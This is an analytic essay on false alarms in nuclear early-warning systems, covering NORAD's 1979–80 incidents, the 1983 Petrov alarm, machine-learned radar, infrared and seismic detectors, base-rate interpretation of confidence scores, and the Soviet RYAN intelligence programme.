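Soviet crews made the same kind of mistake. Podvig describes how, in January 1978, a senior Communist Party official visited a warning radar in the Far East. As a demonstration, the unit's commander ran the radar's combat computer in training mode without telling any superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. Officers at the command centre of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a Soviet computer treated a US missile trajectory that crews used for calibration as real.

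A precaution taken during a false alarm can alarm the other side. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. The following year, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with their own alert, starting a chain reaction. One official replied that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

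### The failed chip and the disagreeing screens

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. Each had the same layout as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In May and June 1980, a faulty circuit in the equipment that assembled these messages replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, in different parts of the message and for different recipients.

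The first error, on May 28, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The second began early on June 3. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence of events. SAC's display showed 2 missiles and then 200, while no other post displayed any. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. At 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already.

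All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater found three reasons in their interviews: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the posts were receiving quite different indications. When the system worked properly, all four posts had the same data, so a real attack should have produced roughly the same count on every screen. Random corruption of separate messages would usually produce different counts. By Bayes' rule, the disagreement was strong evidence of a fault because it was much more probable with a fault than with an attack.

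This check worked only because the chip corrupted each message separately, after NORAD's main computers had finished their analysis. An error at an earlier stage would have put the same false number on every screen, as the test scenario had done in November.

NORAD's own screens never showed the false missiles because they received data by another route. This helped NORAD answer correctly when SAC telephoned, but NORAD could not see what it was sending. SAC could make only some of the comparisons itself, because the satellites and newer coastal radars sent data directly to all four posts, but the northern radars reported only to NORAD. The 2,020 missiles appeared on SAC's display as a report from the northern radars, so SAC had to rely on NORAD's answer and on the fact that the satellites had reported no missiles.

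The alert continued to escalate after the officers had stopped believing the threat was real. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standing procedures, such a conference also set forces in motion, and the Pacific Command's flying command post took off. A command history published by the National Security Archive records that the plane was airborne in seven minutes.

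On June 6 NORAD restored its computers to their June 3 configuration to find the fault, and reproduced it. A program that engineers had installed to stop such messages failed. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the alternate Pentagon post's showed 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines again, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes.

### How many alarms went further

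Hart and Goldwater published official counts for 1979 and the first half of 1980. The counts separate routine missile display conferences from those that officers called to evaluate a possible threat to North America.

| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 |

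Barrett and colleagues note that public data are limited. Their range of 43 to 255 display conferences a year for 1977 to 1983 must cover only those about possible threats, because 1979 alone had more than 1,500 routine ones. The president joins only at the next level up, a missile attack conference.

Sources disagree on how many threat assessment conferences were held in 1979 and 1980. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five because it includes June 6, 1980, while the senators list four. The senators' figure is better. Odom wrote on June 6, in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that staff had kept the alarm below that level, and Brown's memo mentions only a missile display conference.

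Physical events and routine changes to the sensors caused all 3,703 routine conferences. Computers and communications equipment sent false information much less often, perhaps two or three times a year by NORAD's estimate, although nobody had kept records before June 1980. But equipment and data errors caused two of the four threat assessment conferences. Warning crews had daily practice in dismissing odd infrared signals, but an error inside the computers could bypass that check and appear on the screen as an attack by hundreds of missiles.

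### The repairs

NORAD's engineers changed the filler message to report only the state of the line, with no missile counts. They added error-checking codes and a program to compare each outgoing message with its source data. A new display showed NORAD what the other posts were receiving. The Air Force Communications Command checked more than 3,000 wires and corrected the errors it found. The Air Force also built a separate $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs to keep tests off the live system.

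The Joint Chiefs also changed when SAC could act on an unconfirmed warning. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. According to the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, the new rule required SAC to wait until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence or until data arrived directly from the sensors. Waiting made false alerts less likely but left less time to act. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's early moves in June as prudent, because missiles from nearby submarines would leave bombers only a few minutes to escape.

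Both inquiries blamed management as well as hardware, but they disagreed on the remedy. Hart and Goldwater found that three Air Force commands shared responsibility for running the warning system and a fourth developed its equipment. They wanted one commander to manage the system's resources and a separate command to remain responsible for responding to an attack. They also wanted to exempt warning computers from normal federal purchasing rules, under which an upgrade took five to seven years.

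GAO found no evidence that the purchasing rules had caused the failures and saw no need for a new exemption. It blamed the programme's delays and weak performance on divided management and on a 1970 decision that forced NORAD to use a standard military computer without enough capacity. GAO recommended freeing NORAD from that requirement, giving the computers a reliable power supply and supporting NORAD's plans to replace the whole system by the late 1980s. It attributed the false alarms themselves to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages.

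GAO considered the November and June alarms preventable. It was less hopeful about misleading sensor readings such as Mount Hebo's, since "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

### How close 1983 came to war

On the night of September 26, 1983, a computer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for Soviet warning satellites, reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". The satellite system had been in formal service for only nine months. The crew of the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the satellite picture showed no launches, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false. An official commission reportedly concluded that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. The usual explanation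 is sunlight near the autumn equinox, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* names the incident after the equinox.

In the standard account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association repeats his later statement that he broke the rules by not reporting the alert to Moscow. He reasoned that nobody would start a war with just five missiles. If this account is right, a more obedient officer on the same shift might have set off a Soviet attack.

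Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. The system sent the alarm automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army, and it appears to have reached the General Staff. Petrov could not have withheld the alarm, but he contributed the assessment that followed it up the chain. Other accounts of the system suggest that alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and Podvig finds no evidence that senior officers were ready to believe this one or considered acting on it. Even if they had, the most serious step they could have taken at that point was to issue a preliminary command, which would have let a later launch order through but was not itself an order to fire. He concludes that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

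Podvig's account is more convincing about the alarm's route and how many steps remained between it and a launch than about what the generals would have done if Petrov had called the attack real. Podvig acknowledges that there are almost no documents on Soviet incidents and that most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Because the record is so thin, the lack of evidence that the General Staff considered acting is only modest evidence that it did not. The military also took the incident seriously enough for its investigating commission to report to the defence minister.

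The political tension of 1983 affected how likely Soviet commanders thought an attack was before any alarm sounded. A secret US review in 1990 concluded that Washington may inadvertently have put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger" in 1983, as The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely despite the tension, but a general who thought one likely would have given the same alarm more weight.

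Petrov was also somewhat lucky in the kind of error he faced. He doubted the alarm because he knew the new system was unreliable and because he reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more missiles. The second reason would not have applied to the false alarm of November 1979, which showed hundreds of missiles in a realistic pattern. The absence of launches in the satellite picture was a better reason for doubt, because it would have counted against a false alarm of any size.

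### What a record of caught alarms can prove

In November 1979 Brown told Carter that the false alarm that month gave "considerable reassurance", since people and backup systems had corrected the error before it spread. He added that new rules on connecting test computers had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. After the June 1980 alarms, which had an unrelated cause, he wrote that they had weakened his confidence further and that the situation was very serious. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the alarms had in no way brought the United States close to unleashing nuclear war, whereas GAO thought that false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis.

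The checks worked many times. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* argues that so many caught errors are evidence of fairly good checks, though not foolproof ones. Estimates of how good they were depend on which alarms are counted. Suppose that every alarm has the same chance of getting past the checks. Even if that chance were 53%, officers would still catch four alarms in a row 5% of the time, so the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 rule out only failure rates above about 53%. If the 147 display conferences on possible threats are counted instead, the same reasoning puts the upper limit at about 2%. But most of those were probably easy cases, which are poor evidence of how well the checks would catch a realistic false attack.

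In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that all but one recognised the mistake, and that the remaining centre put its division on alert. The order did not authorise a launch, but the centre obeyed it even in peacetime, when there was good reason to doubt it.

Almost all of the known false alarms came in peacetime, when an attack was unlikely and crews found it easier to doubt what they saw. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. He also criticises officials for blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician instead of the design of the system. Podvig writes that Soviet operators caught errors partly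 because they did not trust their equipment. Crews with a more dependable system would see fewer false alarms but would have less reason to question each one.

The record is also incomplete. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis remained almost unknown for many years, and the alarm of May 28, 1980, became public only decades later. The record has a selection effect too, because historians could not compile it if a false alarm had led to a large nuclear war. It can therefore contain only alarms that somebody caught or that did little harm.

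False alarms that were caught do not show how the same crews would handle a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" at the command posts in June 1980 after officers had decided that the data were wrong. They asked whether those officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown had a similar worry and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real alarm.

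## How the errors of machine-learned detectors differ

Cold War warning systems gave false alarms when sunlight and Moon echoes satisfied rules that engineers had written by hand. A learned detector instead uses a rule that machine learning has fitted to example data. In published tests, learned detectors usually miss fewer targets than detectors with hand-written rules, and often give fewer false alarms too. But they are most likely to err when conditions differ from those in the examples, and their accuracy can then fall sharply. They can also give a confidence score of 99% to an alarm that is almost certainly false.

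### Two detectors, step by step

A radar divides its echoes into cells, each covering a small range of distances and sometimes of speeds. The simplest detector raises an alarm whenever the power in a cell exceeds a fixed level. In ordinary receiver noise, a level of 7.6 times the average power produces a false alarm in about 1 of every 2,000 cells. If interference doubles the noise power, the same level produces a false alarm in about 1 of every 45 cells.

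A constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector adjusts to such changes. For each cell it averages the power in the surrounding cells, leaving out the nearest ones because a target's echo can spill into them. It multiplies this average by a constant and raises an alarm if the cell's own power is higher. With N surrounding cells, a desired false-alarm rate P and ideal noise, the constant is:

constant = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1)

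*Neural Network-Based Multi-Target Detection within Correlated Heavy-Tailed Clutter* (Feintuch, Permuter and colleagues, 2022) compares a neural network with constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detectors. A cell-averaging CFAR detector reports a target when the power in a cell exceeds the average of the surrounding cells multiplied by a constant. For the paper's window of 126 surrounding cells, the formula gives a constant of about 7.8 at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,000. If the noise doubles, the average also doubles, so the false-alarm rate stays the same.

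A CFAR detector errs when the surrounding cells do not represent the background in the tested cell. A second target in the window raises the average and can hide the first. Sea waves also produce occasional echoes far stronger than ideal noise would. Such a spike causes a false alarm if it falls in the tested cell, but in a neighbouring cell it raises the threshold and can cause a miss.

The neural network in the same study takes the raw echoes, 64 pulses of 64 samples each, instead of one power value per cell. Layers of weighted sums turn these numbers into a score between 0 and 1 for each distance and each speed. The researchers trained the network on 20,000 frames they had generated, half with simulated targets and half without, using an algorithm that adjusted the weights to bring the scores closer to the correct labels. They then chose a threshold that gave the false-alarm rate they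 wanted on other data. An infrared network works in much the same way but takes pixels instead of echoes. Either kind errs when a pattern that separated targets from clutter in the training data no longer separates them.

Each frame in this study had 2,016 cells and lasted 64 milliseconds, so at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,000 cells, both detectors still produced about one false alarm per frame. A working radar must discard most of these at a later stage by checking whether successive detections form a plausible track.

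In *CFARnet*, Diskin, Beer and colleagues (2022) define the CFAR (constant false-alarm rate) property as a false-alarm rate that, for any given threshold, stays the same whatever the unknown noise conditions. The ordinary neural networks they tested were accurate but lacked this property. A threshold strict enough to keep false alarms at or below 1% in every condition made those networks miss more targets than necessary. The researchers then trained networks with a penalty for scoring samples without targets differently under different noise conditions. This made the false-alarm rate nearly constant with a small loss of accuracy, but very low false-alarm rates, which a warning system needs, remained difficult to hold constant.

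The CFAR guarantee also fails if the noise is not of the assumed kind. Feintuch and colleagues set thresholds on simulated clutter of mixed spikiness, then tested the detectors at three specific levels of spikiness. The network's false-alarm rate drifted less than those of the two CFAR detectors. All three levels were within the network's training range, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar clutter. In a harder test, the researchers added simulated targets to recordings of real clutter from Lake Ontario that they had kept out of training. The network detected more of these targets than the CFAR detectors did at most signal strengths.

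### What the test-ban network found

Nuclear-test monitoring offers a comparison based on years of real operation. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization collects data from a worldwide network of seismic, underwater-sound and low-frequency air-sound stations. For the seismic stations, a simple detector compares the signal's short-term average with its long-term average, much as a CFAR detector compares a cell with its surroundings. Other software then works out which detections at different stations came from the same event. The older program for this, Global Association (GA), searches a global grid of points and applies criteria that specialists tuned by hand.

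A newer program, NET-VISA, starts from the same detections but uses a statistical model of how events produce them. Seismologists specified the physics, such as how long waves take to reach each station. The program learns other quantities, including how far arrival times usually differ from the predictions, from events that analysts have confirmed. It refits many of these quantities every week to the latest 60 days of data. It scores each possible event by comparing the probability that the event happened with the probability that the detections were noise or echoes of something else. NET-VISA is therefore a learned detector with much more hand-written structure than a typical neural network.

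From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's automatic list missed 14% of the events in the analysts' final bulletin, compared with 30% for GA. About 53% of the events on NET-VISA's list did not appear in the final bulletin, compared with 56% for GA. But NET-VISA listed about 16% more events than GA, so its number of unconfirmed events was roughly 9% higher.

An event missing from the final bulletin may still be real, because the bulletin's official criteria exclude events that too few stations recorded. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023) found that these criteria excluded 4% of analyst-confirmed events in 2002 and 26% in 2022. They also found that NET-VISA owed a little of its advantage to forming some events that did not meet the criteria. Applying the criteria to its output reduced its performance by 5%.

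The bulletin is not an independent standard either, because analysts start from GA's list and, since January 2018, have also looked at NET-VISA's additional events. A rerun of data from 2013 avoided this problem by using events that other organisations had located to within 5 kilometres. NET-VISA recovered more of these events than either GA or the analysts.

NET-VISA processes all data in the same way, so it can also catch events that experienced analysts miss. In one test, it flagged 116 further events in three days of data that analysts had already finished reviewing. The analysts accepted 42 as real and rejected the other 74.

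When the program's engineers chose how much past data it should learn from, they gave a false event one-tenth the weight of a miss. That ratio is reasonable when analysts have hours to delete false events, but a missile warning centre would need a different one.

Because NET-VISA uses past earthquakes to estimate where events are likely, some reviewers asked whether it might miss an explosion in a quiet region. Its designers had included a small probability of an event anywhere on Earth. For North Korea's 2013 nuclear test, the unusual location lowered the score by only 12.7 points, and the overall score was 821.5. The strong evidence easily outweighed the low base rate, though a faint signal from the same place would have had a smaller margin. GA had also detected North Korea's tests, so NET-VISA's main advantage is in detecting smaller events.

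A research successor, SIGVISA, works directly on the recorded waves instead of a list of detections. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that SIGVISA found significantly more events than existing systems at the same precision and cut the average location error to a quarter of theirs. Much of the gain was in weak events, which a station's simple detector can discard before any network software receives them.

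### What a score of 99% means

NET-VISA's designers wrote down how common they expected events to be. In a neural network, the expected rate usually comes from the training data without anyone stating it. If half of the training examples are attacks, the network scores new cases as if half of them were attacks too. Half of Feintuch and colleagues' training frames, for example, contained targets, which gave the network many examples to learn from but did not reflect how often a real radar has a target in view.

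Bayes' rule can correct for this. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). If a model's scores are accurate on its training data, the odds implied by a score equal the odds of an attack in that data multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Dividing by the training odds recovers the likelihood ratio, and multiplying by the real odds gives the answer:

true odds = odds implied by the score × (real odds / training odds)

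Suppose half of a model's training examples were attacks, the actual base rate is one in a million, and the model gives a score of 99%. The score implies odds of 99 to 1, but that assumes the training odds of 1 to 1. The actual odds before the score are about 1 to a million, so the odds given the score are about 99 to a million, a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

If only 1% of another model's training examples were attacks, the same score of 99% would imply far stronger evidence, and the corrected probability would be about 1 in 100. An officer therefore cannot interpret a score without knowing what share of the training examples were attacks.

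The correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it does not help a detector separate attacks from harmless events. The model with balanced training data would need a score of 99.9999% to indicate even a 50% chance of attack at a base rate of one in a million. Engineers would need millions of labelled cases to check whether scores that extreme were accurate.

The formula also relies on two assumptions. The first is good calibration, meaning that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If cases with a score of 99% were attacks only 90% of the time in balanced data, the corrected probability would be about 1 in 110,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The second assumption is that attacks and harmless events look the same in use as in training and differ only in how common they are. If a new kind of sun glare resembles a missile, the formula cannot correct for it.

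Legacy sensors have a version of this problem, as NORAD's "high confidence" in the Mount Hebo track showed. A CFAR detector has no mix of training examples to correct for, but an officer must still weigh its alarms against the base rate. A precise percentage from a neural network may be even easier to misread, because it looks like the probability a leader wants to know.

### New backgrounds and new angles

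Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it meets in use. Fu, Wang and colleagues measured its effects in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), using three public collections of infrared images that contain small, faint targets. They trained each learned detector on two collections and tested it on the third. They also tested six detectors that use hand-written rules. The ranges below cover these six detectors and 16 existing learned ones, with false alarms given per million pixels.

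| Test collection | Targets found, hand-written | Targets found, learned | False alarms, hand-written | False alarms, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUAA-SIRST | 83–91% | 93–97% | 20–194 | 7–26 |
| NUDT-SIRST | 59–78% | 72–82% | 77–480 | 38–106 |
| IRSTD-1K | 62–82% | 79–88% | 54–625 | 74–163 |

The learned detectors generally missed fewer targets and gave fewer false alarms than the hand-written ones, even on unfamiliar images. On IRSTD-1K, one hand-written detector gave fewer false alarms than any of the 16 learned detectors, but it found only 65% of the targets.

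The hand-written methods have no training data to become outdated, and in that sense they are, as Fu and colleagues describe them, "insensitive to distribution shifts". But their false-alarm rates still varied considerably between collections. From the best collection to the worst, the rate rose 1.7- to 11-fold for the hand-written detectors and 4- to 19-fold for the learned ones. This is partly because the collections differ in difficulty, but engineers who measured false alarms on one collection would still have had a poor idea of what to expect on another.

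Better training can recover some of the loss. Fu and colleagues found that the collections differed mainly in phase, which describes how the light and dark patterns that make up an image line up. They added a component that varied phase during training. On IRSTD-1K, this cut one network's false alarms from 112 to 39 per million pixels and slightly raised the share of targets it found.

Recognising a type of vehicle in radar images is harder, and the failures are larger. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested networks on images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground in any weather. One network, choosing among 40 types of civilian vehicle, was right 96.8% of the time in the two kinds of scenery used for training but 22.8% of the time in three new ones. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

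Shaya showed that the background caused part of the problem. On an older set of images of ten military vehicles, he erased the vehicle and trained a network on only a thin frame of the surrounding ground. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, because each type had been photographed against ground with its own recognisable texture. In the test with new scenery, removing most of the background raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background contributed to the errors but explained only a small part of the drop. The full effect may be larger, because the remaining square still included some ground around the vehicle.

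The angle of view also matters. Shaya gave networks the same number of training images but varied how steeply the radar looked down. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the 40-vehicle collection, reports that two networks performed very well despite changes in the radar's frequency band and polarisation, but that changes of scene and large changes of angle remained unsolved problems.

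In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and ten other types at only one, then tested them at the angle those ten lacked. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks labelled 89.5% of the images of the ten types as one of the other 30. Accuracy on the ten was 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle, but adding such images for the 30 types reduced it to 9.0%, apparently because the networks came to treat the look of that angle as a sign of those types. Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, though the experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence scores.

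Legacy systems also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Shaya cites research from 2004 and 2005 which found that several earlier recognition methods had exploited the same background textures. The Soviet satellite software of 1983 apparently failed in lighting that its designers had not allowed for. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green observe in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that rule-based systems often perform poorly in new situations. But an engineer can read a hand-written rule and ask when its assumptions fail, whereas someone has to discover a neural network's hidden assumptions by experiment, as Shaya did by erasing the vehicles.

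Some of these failures are predictable enough to guard against. The angle of a radar image is always known, so Shaya proposes that software refer an image to an analyst when its angle is too far from that of the nearest training example. A warning system could apply a similar rule to the position of the Sun or the season. Such a rule would not help with a difference that nobody had thought to record.

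### Training for an attack that has never happened

Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear missile attack. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, argue that missile launches are too infrequent to train a warning system well, so engineers will have to use simulations. The simulations will depend on intelligence about the adversary's missiles, and that intelligence may be wrong. A model fitted too closely to known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Shaya's results support this concern, because his networks assigned vehicles to the types for which they had the most suitable examples.

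The shortage of training data may be less severe than it seems, because missile warning crews regularly observe tests, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars. Developers can use these observations to train a detector to recognize a rocket's exhaust, but not to recognize hundreds of simultaneous launches or an enemy's attempts to conceal them.

Simulation can also make a detector look better than it is. In *Radar Intelligent Detection with Coarse-Grained Labels*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a network with four CFAR detectors in real sea clutter. The network found more targets at every signal strength tested, with a low rate of false alarms. When the target was ten times as strong as the clutter, it found 99.99% of targets and gave a false alarm in fewer than one in a million cells. But they simulated every target as a single point and took the training and test data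 from one recording of one stretch of sea. The experiment shows that the network can learn a known target in known clutter very well, but it does not show how the network would perform on another day or with a real ship.

Designers of older sensors have also had to guess what an attack would look like. If their intelligence about a missile's brightness was wrong, a hand-written threshold would be wrong too. But a simple threshold has few settings that a mistaken simulation could distort, whereas a neural network can learn small features of simulated missiles that no real missile has.

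Nuclear tests are extremely rare, but earthquakes send similar waves through the same rock to the same stations, and analysts confirm tens of thousands of events a year. NET-VISA could learn from these events how its network of stations behaves, without needing many explosions. A missile warning system could learn in the same way from ordinary launches and harmless hot spots, and would need simulation only for the parts of an attack that have no peacetime equivalent.

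### Copies of one model

Two copies of a model give the same answer when they receive the same data. If several command posts each ran a copy, their agreement would show that the communications lines were working but would not be further evidence of an attack. A mistake inside the model would put the same false attack on every screen, as test data did in November 1979.

Copies of hand-written software have the same weakness. Machine learning may make it more common, because good training data is scarce and several teams may build on the same dataset or pre-trained model. A single model that combined infrared and radar data could also misread both, which would undermine dual phenomenology.

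Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. Shaya's experiments support the emphasis on data. He compared two networks of different designs, one first trained on ordinary photographs and the other on about 180,000 radar images. After further training on the same vehicle collections, both relied on the background, and the radar-trained network did so more. Changing the design and early training was not enough to remove a shortcut in the final training data.

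### Deliberate deception

An enemy can try to deceive a warning system by hiding real missiles or by creating signs of missiles that do not exist. Falcone and colleagues think that a nuclear power is more likely to try to hide missiles, to gain time for a strike, and that a terrorist group or weaker state is more likely to try to fake them, to provoke a war between others. Decoys, jamming and false data on a communications line can affect both legacy sensors and learned detectors.

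Learned detectors have two further weaknesses. Horowitz and colleagues describe inputs designed to make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence, and in 2019 they knew of no complete solution. Such an input need not look to a person like the thing the network mistakes it for. An attacker could also tamper with the training data so that the model learned to make errors before anyone used it. A hand-written detector has no training data to corrupt, although an attacker could alter its code.

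In both cases the attacker needs a way to influence what the detector receives, which is harder with a military satellite than with a public website. Independent sensors and access to the unprocessed data remain useful defences, because a trick designed for one model may not affect a radar that works on different principles.

### Which results apply to missile warning

NET-VISA is the closest parallel. It combines reports from a worldwide network, looks for events that are sometimes very faint, and has run alongside the older software on live data for years. Its record is good evidence that a learned system can halve misses without raising the share of false events. However, the automatic list takes about six hours to produce, and analysts then review it. A system in which about half the listed events do not reach the final bulletin would be useless for alerting a president, though it could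 help a crew decide where to look.

The infrared results apply only partly to missile warning. The benchmark detectors work on single images, while missile warning satellites take repeated images and can follow a moving point. A rocket booster is also much brighter than most targets in these collections. The results are more relevant to dim objects, such as some hypersonic weapons, but any infrared detector could show the same wide variation in false alarms between backgrounds. The tests in sea clutter apply even less directly to large warning radars, which mostly watch objects high above the surface.

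Shaya's figure of 22.8% comes from a test of choosing among 40 similar vehicles. That is much harder than deciding whether a rocket is present, so the figure does not predict how well software would detect missiles. His work applies better to strategic warning, where software might search radar images for mobile missile launchers leaving their bases. A network that had learned to recognise launchers by the ground around their garrisons could fail just when they dispersed into a forest. The same difficulties affect software that judges bomb damage from images.

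The most informative test for missile warning would resemble the one in Vienna. Engineers would fix the model and its threshold, run the model alongside the existing system, and count false alarms and missed launches in seasons, lighting and regions missing from the training data.

Such a test could establish the false-alarm rate fairly well. To show with 95% confidence that a detector gives fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 ten-minute windows, engineers would need about 300,000 quiet windows with no false alarms. That is nearly six years of data, but they could replay old recordings much faster. Misses are harder to measure. Detecting all of 100 real launches would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%, and those launches would be tests and routine flights, not an attack by an enemy trying to avoid detection.

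## How warning analytics and language models create false alarms

Analysts use warning analytics to judge things that no sensor can observe directly, such as an enemy's plans or the contents of a ship's hold. A crew that tracks a missile on radar will learn within half an hour whether it was real, but an analyst who concludes that an enemy is preparing to attack may never learn whether that was right. If no attack comes, the enemy may have cancelled it, postponed it or never planned it. With no physical event to check their conclusions against, analysts can keep using a bad method for years.

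### From weak signs to a report

Warning analysis has roughly five steps, whether people or software do it. Collectors gather signs, such as troop movements and intercepted messages. Analysts or programs weight each sign by how strongly it suggests an attack, combine the weighted signs into one judgement, summarise it for busy readers and circulate the result.

| Step | How an error can enter | What later readers cannot see |
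|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Collectors look only for signs of attack | Reassuring signs that nobody reported |
| Weighting | Someone guesses how much a sign matters | That the weight was a guess |
| Fusing | One fact counts several times, or software joins unrelated records | Which sign decided the result |
| Summarising | "May be" becomes "is", or a program adds a claim found in no source | Doubts and other explanations |
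| Circulating | Several offices repeat one claim | That every version has the same origin |

Combining warning signs as if they were independent badly overstates the probability of an attack when the signs share a cause. This is similar to a common-cause failure in machines. For example, an attack might have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and analysts might observe ten signs, each three times as probable before an attack as at other times. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds of an attack by about 59,000, which raises its probability to about 86%. If all ten come from one military exercise, they are worth little more than a single sign, and the probability is about 0.03%.

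### The RYAN programme

In May 1981 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB intelligence service, told a KGB conference that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. The KGB then began RYAN, a worldwide search for signs of a surprise attack, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe the programme in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, using files from the Stasi, the East German security service that assisted the KGB.

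In February 1983, KGB headquarters in Moscow sent its London officers a list of 20 tasks, which included looking for evacuation sites, estimating the stocks in blood banks, and watching the people who would make nuclear decisions, as well as the heads of churches and banks. By 1986 the KGB had a catalogue of 292 signs in five categories (political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic), including some about the White House parking lot. The Stasi believed it could cover 226 of the signs, at least in part. The KGB created 300 positions to transmit and evaluate the reports.

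Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described a vicious circle in which officers had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it, and Moscow became "duly alarmed by what they reported and demanded more". Moscow treated such reports as evidence, although a report that an officer must send whether or not the enemy is preparing for war has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and, by Bayes' rule, should barely change the estimated chance of war.

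Many of the individual signs were sensible. Jones argues that the full catalogue makes the programme look more rational than the shorter list Gordievsky had published. RYAN's watchers discovered, for example, two presidential planes equipped to operate during a nuclear war. But a government that feared a Soviet attack would want such planes as much as one that planned to strike first.

Exercises were a particular problem because they produce many signs of an attack at once. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The wider manoeuvres around it brought 16,000 troops from the United States to Europe. Participants put on protective gear against chemical attack and practised a new format for nuclear release messages. The RYAN catalogue listed large troop flights, protective gear and changes in communications as signs of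 a coming attack.

Gordievsky recalled that on November 8 or 9 Moscow sent its officers in Western Europe urgent telegrams about a nonexistent alert at US bases. The telegrams implied that one possible explanation was the countdown to a first strike. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Historians do not have RYAN's report for that month, so they cannot say how much the programme contributed.

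RYAN also had a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength and would warn when the Soviet position had declined so far that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified. This description comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that described relations in 1983 as being on a hair trigger. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the review as saying that the model used "over 40,000 weighted elements" and that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on it.

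Those weights must have rested largely on judgement, because nobody could have fitted them to a record of past nuclear attacks. The model also measured strength, so it could show that the United States was ahead but not whether it intended to attack. The claim of heavy dependence is uncertain too. According to the Stasi files, the KGB was still revising its plans to obtain reliable equipment, and Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, warned that Soviet computing plans might never be carried out.

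KGB officials recognized some of the danger. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of foreign intelligence, told Wolf that the signs needed to be more precise and spoke of "the problem of not getting deceived". Wolf wrote afterwards that someone had to keep checking whether events really amounted to a crisis.

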